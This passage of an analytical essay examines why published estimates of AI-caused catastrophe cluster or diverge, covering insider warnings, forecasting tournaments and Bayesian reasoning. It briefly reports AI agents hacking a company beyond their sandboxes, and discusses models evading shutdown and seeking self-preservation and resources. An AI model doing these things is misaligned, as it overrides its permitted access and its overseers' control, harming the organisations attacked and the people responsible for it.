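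Extreme answers raise a similar problem. If the friend at the restaurant said that each diner owed more than the entire bill, the others could reasonably dismiss the answer. Some people might treat Yampolskiy's 99.999999% or Andreessen's 0% that way. But people who exclude answers that seem absurd to them are partly using their own opinion to decide whose opinions count. In some models of opinion, people who listen only to those with views close to their own end up in separate groups.

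Even if there is a strong case for deference, forecasters still have to decide which estimate to publish. Someone choosing a career or a policy should probably use the all-things-considered estimate, which takes other people's views into account. People trying to form their own opinion would learn more from a forecaster's independent impression, because it contains whatever that forecaster has to add.

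### What AI developers say in private

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after about three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

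Evan Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct, and gave his own estimate of over 10% for the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Lichtenberg reports that another colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo also quotes Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

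These statements are good evidence that serious concern is common inside the companies. Axios reporters provide some outside support, since they had spoken to dozens of employees over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". But there is much less evidence for Coxon's more specific claim about softening. He named no executive and gave no pair of public and private estimates. He also spoke of phrasing, which a person can soften without changing a number. An executive who says "a real risk" to a journalist and "I'm terrified" to a colleague might mean 20% both times.

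Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called the post vague and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who wanted proof of specific negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about the companies. Coxon himself acknowledged that he wasn't revealing hidden beliefs of the industry's leaders, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. His acknowledgment is some evidence against a large gap between what the leaders say in public and what they think, though their fears may just have been an open secret.

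Hubinger may also have softened his figure. "Over 10%" is true for anyone who believes 11% or 60%, so a person can say it honestly while staying close to the numbers that others give. There is no evidence that Hubinger privately holds a much higher figure, but his statement doesn't rule it out. The wording is also easy to misread. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reported that he put the chance under 10%.

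Hubinger soon posted a follow-up saying that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present AI has little chance of gaining that kind of power. Gold and colleagues reported that Anthropic pointed to this post when CNN asked for comment. Both posts can be true, because the follow-up is about present models and the earlier post is about the next ten years. But a company that answers questions about the next ten years by citing a claim about present models makes the risk sound smaller without disputing anyone's estimate.

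Paul Christiano published his one-year and three-year estimates the same week that the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he called the figures an "all-things-considered risk", which suggests that he had taken other people's views into account. Unlike Hinton, he didn't give a separate estimate that left those views out, so readers can't tell how much they changed his figures.

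One commenter on Christiano's statement thought he was writing more softly than he otherwise would have because he was now a director. The commenter still found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, and suggested that the danger had become more immediate. When asked about the agreement he had signed when he left OpenAI, Christiano confirmed that it was the company's standard one and that he hadn't discussed it publicly before. Such agreements included a promise not to disparage the company, which might have discouraged criticism of OpenAI but doesn't explain a particular estimate of AI risk.

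Others rejected the extinction warning. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, called the warning a "doom loop". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, knew of no realistic way for AI to kill every human.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon was sincere and that many employees at leading labs shared his views. But he argued that life inside the labs, where people work with "a religious energy", distorts their forecasts. He thought complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing. If Lambert is right, the more important conformity is inside the companies, and it raises estimates.

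### Whether people give lower numbers under their own names

Well before Coxon's post, some safety researchers suspected public estimates were too low. The MIRI employee behind the 2021 survey expected anonymous answers to be more pessimistic than public ones. He thought people sound like sober scientists when they call a risk unlikely but worrying, and like doomsday prophets when they call it likely. People might also keep high estimates to themselves for fear of causing a panic or being accused of causing one.

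A researcher who commented on the results had noticed the effect in themselves. After two conversations with people they thought high numbers would put off, they realised they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of transformative AI arriving within ten years. The same person gave 65% in the 2020 survey but felt uneasy about it, even though they thought the answers were anonymous, because they expected respected colleagues to say only 10%.

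MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urged people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe. Its author, Nate Soares, thought listeners take a view more seriously when the speaker treats it as sensible, and react badly when the speaker seems ashamed of it. A reader who recommended the essay admitted they had been more cautious in public than they now wished, partly because others had advised it. This is direct evidence that some people hold back, but it doesn't show how much their stated estimates would change if they didn't.

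The surveys give mixed support to the idea that people offer higher estimates when they are anonymous. The 2021 answers were higher than most earlier estimates from people at similar organisations, ranking roughly fourth among 15. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures, and if anonymity alone made people more pessimistic, those should have been high too. The number of MIRI staff who answered is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Some respondents may also have given higher answers because they knew that the person asking was worried about AI, a pressure that anonymity doesn't remove.

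In more recent comparisons, however, named estimates from safety researchers are higher than anonymous ones. Eight of the 11 safety researchers in the volunteers' table put the risk at 50% or more under their own names, while the medians in the anonymous surveys of 2020 and 2021 and at the 2026 summit ranged from 10% to 30%.

That doesn't refute the idea that people soften their estimates in public, because those with very high estimates may be more eager to publish them. A proper test would be to ask the same people the same question twice, once anonymously and once for publication, varying which came first. Hinton is the only prominent person whose two figures are both known, and he gave both in public.

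### P(doom) as a sign of membership

Some critics regard p(doom) as more a social signal than a measurement. They think giving a number shows that the speaker belongs to a group that has thought seriously about AI risk. One critic collected a Twitter joke that anyone whose p(doom) was too low could lose access to the "EA [effective altruism] cuddle pile". If Anyone Builds It complains that people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers "a bit like baseball cards", as though they had nothing to do with real deaths.

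Public remarks show how casually some of the numbers arise. Jan Leike's range of 10–90% came from an interviewer, who offered it as his own guess in 2023. Leike said it was probably the range he would give too. The same year, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was asked for her chance of dying from AI before 2100. "Off the top of my head", she said, it was "like 20 percent or something". Her answer is in the 10–25% band but isn't on the volunteers' table. Leike and Krakovna may well have thought hard about AI risk, but not necessarily about the numbers they gave.

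Groups also consider some estimates more respectable than others. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo put the risk at 70% and said that people below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". One writer described feeling social pressure to accept that multiplying probabilities, as Joe Carlsmith does, biases estimates downwards, a claim the writer had questioned. Conformity would push a low estimate up among people like these, but would more likely push a high estimate down among journalists, officials or investors.

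Someone who speaks to both audiences might therefore settle on a figure between 10% and 25%, which is high enough for safety researchers to take seriously and low enough not to sound fanatical elsewhere. The volunteers' table loosely fits this explanation, since the estimates from Amodei, Hinton and Musk, who reach very large audiences, fall between those of most safety researchers and most outsiders. But the same pattern would appear if everyone reported what they believed. Evidence of someone giving different figures to different audiences, as the researcher with the two awkward conversations did, would make the explanation more convincing.

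People also interpret the same number differently. Axios explains that within an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outside, people compare it with a 10% chance that a plane will crash. A researcher who picks 10% as a modest way to say "I don't know, but this is serious" may therefore alarm the public far more than intended. Two researchers who both use 10% this way agree on how to express uncertainty, but not necessarily on the size of the risk.

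### The incentives of lab leaders

The heads of AI companies have unusually strong reasons to choose their estimates carefully. An estimate near zero would make their spending on safety seem to be for show, while one above 50% would lead people to ask why they are building the technology. An estimate between the two lets a company warn about AI and continue to develop it.

Amodei is the obvious example of someone who might choose an estimate to sound moderate. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argued that he wants Anthropic to seem "reasonable", like the centrists of AI safety, and that his mild policy proposals don't match the dangers he describes. The article is about policy, though, and doesn't claim that his private estimate is higher. His 25% was also hardly reassuring, and it was at the top of the 10–25% range, so it would have been an odd choice if he wanted to sound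 moderate.

Other critics suspect the opposite motive, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful or to attract favourable regulation. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post either as a disastrous gaffe or as deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing. The post can't easily be evidence for both. If it was marketing, it was risky, because David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called for the listing to wait until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims.

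Coxon's finances make the marketing theory less plausible in his case. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced by Zeteo that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving. That is easier to say than to do, but Coxon did give up his equity by leaving.

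Companies' incentives also don't all favour the same view of AI risk. Most heads of the largest technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, have played down or dismissed extinction risk, while warnings have come mainly from specialised AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman's public statements became milder for a time as OpenAI grew, but by September 2026 he described AI development as entering a frightening phase. Incentives may well influence what these leaders say, but they can explain a high estimate, a low one or a refusal to give one. Without evidence of what a leader says in private, they don't show whether a particular estimate is too high or too low.

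### How far Hinton's explanation extends

Hinton's account shows that deference can move an estimate from above 50% into the 10–25% range, but not that anyone else's estimate entered that range the same way. Bengio built his 20% from several inputs, and Christiano broke his 2023 figures down by outcome. Either may also have given some weight to his colleagues' opinions, but neither said that his own view was much higher than the estimate he gave.

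Published estimates are also too spread out for people in general to be deferring as strongly as Hinton. If everyone gave their own view a weight of 0.11 and a shared average the rest, their stated estimates would be only a ninth as far apart as their independent impressions. The middle half of the estimates in the volunteers' table spans about 64 points, so the middle half of the independent impressions would have to span about 576, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. At least some of these people must be giving their own views far more weight than Hinton seems to give his.

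## Shared evidence and structured debate

People could also arrive at similar estimates without copying or deferring to anyone, because they watched the same events. Everyone who states a p(doom) today has seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their successors, and most have heard the same arguments. But under Bayes' rule, seeing the same evidence doesn't by itself make estimates converge.

Suppose an AI system does something alarming, and everyone agrees that this was three times as likely to happen if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each person then multiplies their odds of catastrophe by three.

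| Estimate before | Odds before | Odds after | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 297 to 1 | 99.7% |

All four people have moved by 1.1 units of log-odds, so on that scale they disagree as much as before. In percentage points, the gap between the first two has grown from 9 to 22, while the gap between the last two has halved.

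The 10–25% band is 1.1 units wide in log-odds, so evidence that two people read the same way can bring both into it only if their odds were already within a factor of three of each other. Someone at 1% and someone at 50% start 4.6 units apart, so no amount of such evidence will put both in the band.

A lot of shared evidence can bring two people's estimates within a few percentage points of each other, but only near 0% or 100%. For example, suppose two people are wondering whether a coin is fair or lands heads 70% of the time. One puts the chance that it is biased at 1%, and the other at 50%. They toss it 100 times and get 70 heads, which is about 3,700 times more likely if the coin is biased. Their estimates are now 97.4% and 99.97%, so for practical purposes they agree. This works because they have a lot of informative evidence and agree about what each toss means. With AI catastrophe,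 nobody can observe repeated trials, and people disagree about what the evidence means.

That second disagreement could even produce a cluster. If the person at 1% thinks recent events are 15 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, their estimate rises to 13%. If the person at 50% thinks the same events are five times more likely if catastrophe isn't coming, their estimate falls to 17%. Both estimates are then between 10% and 25%, even though the two people drew opposite conclusions from the same events.

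*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational Bayesians who start with identical priors (their probabilities before seeing any evidence) cannot disagree once their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and it is especially doubtful here, since people differ over AI risk partly because they start from different assumptions about how the world works.

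### The 2022 tournament

If people disagreed mainly because they had different evidence, a long and careful exchange of arguments should reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks. In four stages, participants made individual forecasts, wrote out their reasons and refined both in teams. Each team then summarised its members' main arguments.

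Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. Even so, few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these final medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

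| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 1.8 |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.38% | 2.1 |

On extinction, the two groups finished nearly twice the width of the band apart, and both were below it.

Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain some of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Without that assumption, the same people's medians for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%, so the assumption narrows the gap in log-odds by about a sixth. When they assumed instead that AI would cause an economic boom, with world output at least 15% above its previous peak,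 the medians were 1% and 3%, which narrows the gap by about half. These comparisons are rough because the follow-up questions didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

The rest of the disagreement seems to have been about how to weigh considerations that both sides already knew. Some participants argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

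Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of their views and didn't expect to be proved wrong soon. In support of the second explanation, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how worried others were.

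They may well be right about confirmation, but Bayesians would not necessarily have converged either. An argument is new evidence only to someone who hasn't already considered it, and even new evidence leaves the gap between people's log-odds unchanged if they all give it the same weight.

The tournament's format may also have hindered discussion that might have brought the groups closer together. In comments on the announcement, one participant doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated topics and had wanted video calls. Another said that feedback often took more than a week and that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

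### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), fixed several of these problems. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended some of the concerned participants. Moderators ran about 35 video calls, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

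Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe was defined narrowly as human extinction, or a collapse so severe that humanity's population or economy stayed tiny for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
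| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 units to 5.3. The remaining log-odds gap was almost five times the width of the 10–25% band. The concerned group's median was inside the band throughout, but its members' estimates ranged from far below the band to far above it.

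The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed their change to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk since GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because they had come to think a slowdown in AI research was more likely. The sceptics' median hardly changed over the same two months.

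Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, although some people felt misunderstood. The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group reasoned from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that has often wiped out large mammals. It was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger.

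This outcome isn't typical of adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in others reported some change in anyone's beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. But researchers in many of those projects could test the disputed claim with an experiment, which isn't possible with human extinction.

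### Why the best questions close so little of the gap

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these had to resolve by 2030. Of about 250 ideas, the best for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

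| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | – |

If METR found these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more so. They would move closer only if METR did not find them and Yael became less worried. A compromise between their two forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities. Weighting the gap in each case by its probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a reduction of 1 point. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, a reduction of about 1.2 points, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then convert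 the result into points. Either way, answering the best question they found should close only about a twentieth of the gap.

This is partly because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%. If METR had found the abilities, the median sceptic would have moved from 0.1% to 1%, a change of about 2.3 log-odds units. Such an event could bring the groups much closer in log-odds, but the median sceptic gave it only a 1% chance.

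Another reason is that events before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about the seven decades that follow. The groups also cared about different questions. The concerned participants wanted to know whether researchers would solve alignment, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in AI systems caught seeking power.

Both groups would have learned most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mainly treat such changes as a sign that new information had appeared. If so, what people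 count as evidence depends partly on whose opinions they trust.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of several bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median concerned participant gave 40%. On this broader question, the medians differ by only 0.4 units of log-odds, compared with 5.3 for catastrophe by 2100, and both are above the 10–25% band. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called the sceptics' view of the long run one of the project's most thought-provoking results. The groups still disagreed about when AI would become the main force shaping the future, with the sceptics expecting it around 2450 and the concerned group around 2045.

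### What the accuracy check found

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 tournament questions had resolved. If one group had been much more accurate, the other would have had a reason to defer to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| Result | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
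|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results are independent. They aren't, because a general improvement in language models would raise all these scores at once.

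The experts' advantage also didn't extend to other subjects. They overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did, and the two groups were almost equally accurate across all resolved questions. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whether a superforecaster at 0.38% or an expert at 3% should change their estimate. They do suggest that the superforecasters should expect faster progress, but a forecaster who misjudged when AI would win an Olympiad medal could still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

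### A room that moved away from the band

A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 shows that a shared experience can change estimates quickly. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human survival. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median was already above the 10–25% band and moved further from it, by about 0.85 in log-odds, although 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Both medians are midpoints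 of 20-point ranges, so the exact change is uncertain.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts if the talk was new evidence to some people and already familiar to others. The event also made the audience less alike in one respect. Beforehand, estimates had no significant relationship with familiarity with the arguments, but afterwards the people who knew the arguments best tended to give lower numbers.

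The change may exaggerate how far the arguments persuaded people. Soares made the case and then helped measure its effect, and some people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer after hearing him, even anonymously. Ten experts are too few to support a conclusion, and only two of them changed their answers. A talk by a sceptic might have lowered the same audience's answers.

One-to-one debates also seem to move people by modest amounts. On one podcast, a student's p(doom) rose from 3% to 8% during a discussion, according to *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, and the host called this one of the biggest changes he had seen on the show. In log-odds, that shift is slightly smaller than the gap between 10% and 25%.

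### Stable estimates during rapid progress

Some public estimates, such as Amodei's and Hinton's, have changed little even though AI has advanced enormously since 2023, which is odd if they follow the evidence. In mid-2024, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI, but by the end of 2025 it was solving problems designed for top human experts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. By July 2026, it had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own, for example on the unit distance problem, a famous question about points in a plane (Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*).

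Good and bad news may have cancelled out. If faster progress tripled someone's odds of catastrophe and a stronger government response cut them to a third, the estimate would end where it began. Some participants in the adversarial collaboration reasoned this way. One said that a METR finding of dangerous abilities would make a good policy response more likely but leave less time for it, and didn't know "how it all washes out". Such a balance is plausible for one person over one period, but it would be a strange coincidence if it happened for Amodei, Hinton and everyone else whose estimate didn't change, especially if none of them reported a different number in between.

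Another possibility is that they had already expected the progress. News that someone was nearly certain to hear can't change their estimate much. Suppose a person puts the risk at 20% and is 90% sure that powerful AI will arrive. If it does, a consistent estimate can rise to at most 22%, because 90% of the new estimate can't exceed the original 20%. In the collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

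Many participants also said in advance that better AI would barely affect their estimates. If AI solved a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, the median estimate among concerned participants would be 20%, compared with about 24% if it didn't. Among sceptics, the median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The developer known as 15 reacted to the Navier–Stokes proof much as these sceptics had said they themselves would.

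But expecting powerful AI eventually is different from expecting it this soon. The tournament's low forecasts for the Olympiad medal show that the speed of progress surprised even well-informed people. Anyone who thinks safety research needs time should have become more worried after this surprise, at least about the next few years. The "already expected" explanation therefore works better for people who predicted the pace than for those who predicted only that powerful AI would eventually arrive. It also works better for estimates without a deadline, such as Amodei's, than for a forecast about a particular decade.

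One possible explanation is that the figures don't follow the evidence closely. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability may be the wrong way to express it. Its example is a die with some hidden faces. If one face definitely has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. New information could narrow such a range without giving anyone a reason to pick a particular number inside it.

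Amodei's 2023 range of 10–25% is wide enough to hide a real change in his view. His public statements are consistent with a best guess of 25% in both 2023 and 2025, but also with a rise from 10% to 25%. That rise would triple his odds, the same increase that the alarming behaviour in the first example would produce.

Prior expectation is probably the best explanation for people who were already confident that powerful AI was coming soon, but it is hard to verify after the fact. The collaboration's participants wrote down beforehand how particular events would change their estimates, so by the end of 2030 the institute can ask them again and check whether their estimates changed as they predicted, which it can't do with Amodei's two figures.

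## Whether and why estimates near 0% and 99% held

The four people most often quoted at the extremes have kept their positions since 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy still think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, while Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen still reject the idea. It is less clear whether their numbers changed, because only Yampolskiy seems to have given a new one in 2026.

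| Person | Estimates | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Over 90% (March 2023, Alexander's impression), 99.5% and over 95% (both undated) | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence (January) |
| Yampolskiy | 99.999999% (spring 2024), 99.9% within 100 years (June 2024), 99.99% once superintelligence exists (January 2026) | Humanity has already lost the battle for control (April) |
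| LeCun | Under 1% (2023), under 0.01% (2024) | Not worried "at all" about extinction (October) |
| Andreessen | 0% (2024) | The biggest barriers to AI's benefits are often institutional (June) |

### What the four have said

Yudkowsky's pessimism is older than the public debate. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment. In the New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%. That is 3.1 log-odds units above 90%, but it doesn't show that he became more pessimistic, because Alexander's "over 90%" includes 99.5%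 and the meeting took place some time before the article.

Yudkowsky's main claim is conditional. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he maintained at a debate in January 2026 that everyone dies if anyone builds a "black-box" superintelligence, one whose workings people don't understand. His overall estimate also depends on how likely he thinks it is that someone will build one. If he put the risk at 99% if one is built, and the chance of that happening at 95%, his overall estimate would be about 94%. If a campaign for a ban then led him to lower the chance of building one to 70%, his overall estimate would fall to about 69% without any change in his argument.

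This is one reason *If Anyone Builds It* calls a single p(doom) defeatist. One person may give a high number because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. Yudkowsky seems closer to the second view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary in September by giving away 1,000 electronic copies and appealing for "all hands on deck".

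Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has given several estimates of p(doom). TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* reported his highest figure as a reply to Musk's 10–20%. A couple of months later, according to Business Insider, he told Lex Fridman the chance was 99.9% within the next hundred years. In the podcast *AI Risk Expert* (Neel and Yampolskiy, 2026), he put the chance of extinction at 99.99% after superintelligence is created.

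Taken literally, the drop from 99.999999% to 99.9% is 11.5 units of log-odds, more than ten times the width of the 10–25% band. Yampolskiy obviously hadn't become that much more hopeful in two months. All three of his figures mean that he is practically certain, and the number of nines carries little information. His highest figure has three more nines than the 99.999% rejected on Yudkowsky's own website.

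LeCun's figures are just as hard to compare. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a 2023 post by LeCun as giving a p(doom) below 1%, while the volunteers' table lists him at under 0.01% in 2024. Both figures are upper limits, so someone whose estimate stayed at 0.001% could have given both.

LeCun's recent position is much clearer. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) interviewed him after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own that summer. He said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the incidents on poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called them "totally preventable".

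Andreessen argued in a June 2023 essay that AI is a machine and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will", as quoted in Fudzilla's *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023). The volunteers' table dates his 0% estimate to June 2024. In Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he discussed how regulation and shortages of infrastructure hold AI back. His concern about these obstacles suggests that he hasn't come to expect catastrophe, but it isn't a new estimate.

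### Repeated estimates and reprinted ones

LeCun's October interview and Yampolskiy's January podcast are fresh statements of their views, which each man had a chance to change. Axios printed Yampolskiy's 99.99% in September 2026, but this added no evidence about what he thought that month, because a number reprinted in a list shows only that nobody has replaced the entry.

Some re-released statements look new. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) is a conversation about Andreessen's essay that a podcast released again in 2026. A listener who checked only the episode's date would mistake an opinion more than two years old for a current one. He may well still hold it, but the recording isn't evidence that he does.

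Combining a person's old and new estimates can also make a change of mind look like a range of uncertainty. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who expressed scepticism about AI doom in a 2018 book, was still arguing against it in November 2026. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) says Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Alexander gave the higher figure in 2023 and the lower one in 2026.

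According to the headline of a new interview, LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, but in the article he uses those words about the rogue-agent incidents. Anyone compiling estimates could easily record the headline as 0%, although LeCun has dismissed the danger without calling it impossible.

### Whether the group above 80% grew

Seven people on the volunteers' table give estimates entirely above 80%. Only Yudkowsky and Hendrycks have figures that clearly go back to 2023. The figures for the other five (Critch, Duvenaud, Leahy, Tegmark and Yampolskiy) date from 2024 or later, so the recorded size of the group has grown from two to seven.

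It's much less clear that anyone joined because they changed their mind. None of the five has a known earlier estimate below 80%, and the date of an interview may only show when someone first asked them for an estimate. Of the seven, only Hendrycks is known to have raised his estimate from a much lower number, and he did so before 2024.

New high estimates in late 2026 were below 80%. In October, Alex Turner put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He added that it "depends on what we do next". In November, safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic warned of a 50% risk to humanity by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026).

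Both estimates cover short periods, so either person could still belong to the most pessimistic group, those above 80%, over a longer one. Jurkovic would belong to it if he put the risk after surviving to 2030 above 60%, because 60% of the remaining 50% would add 30 percentage points to his original 50%. Turner would need to put the risk after the first ten years above 70%. The two estimates therefore don't show that the group is shrinking, but they don't add to it either.

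### How the arguments lead to extreme numbers

People near 99% generally think that catastrophe is what happens unless somebody prevents it. Growiec and Prettner set out several reasons why prevention might be difficult:

- An AI can be very intelligent and still have goals that are bad for people.
- Almost any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.
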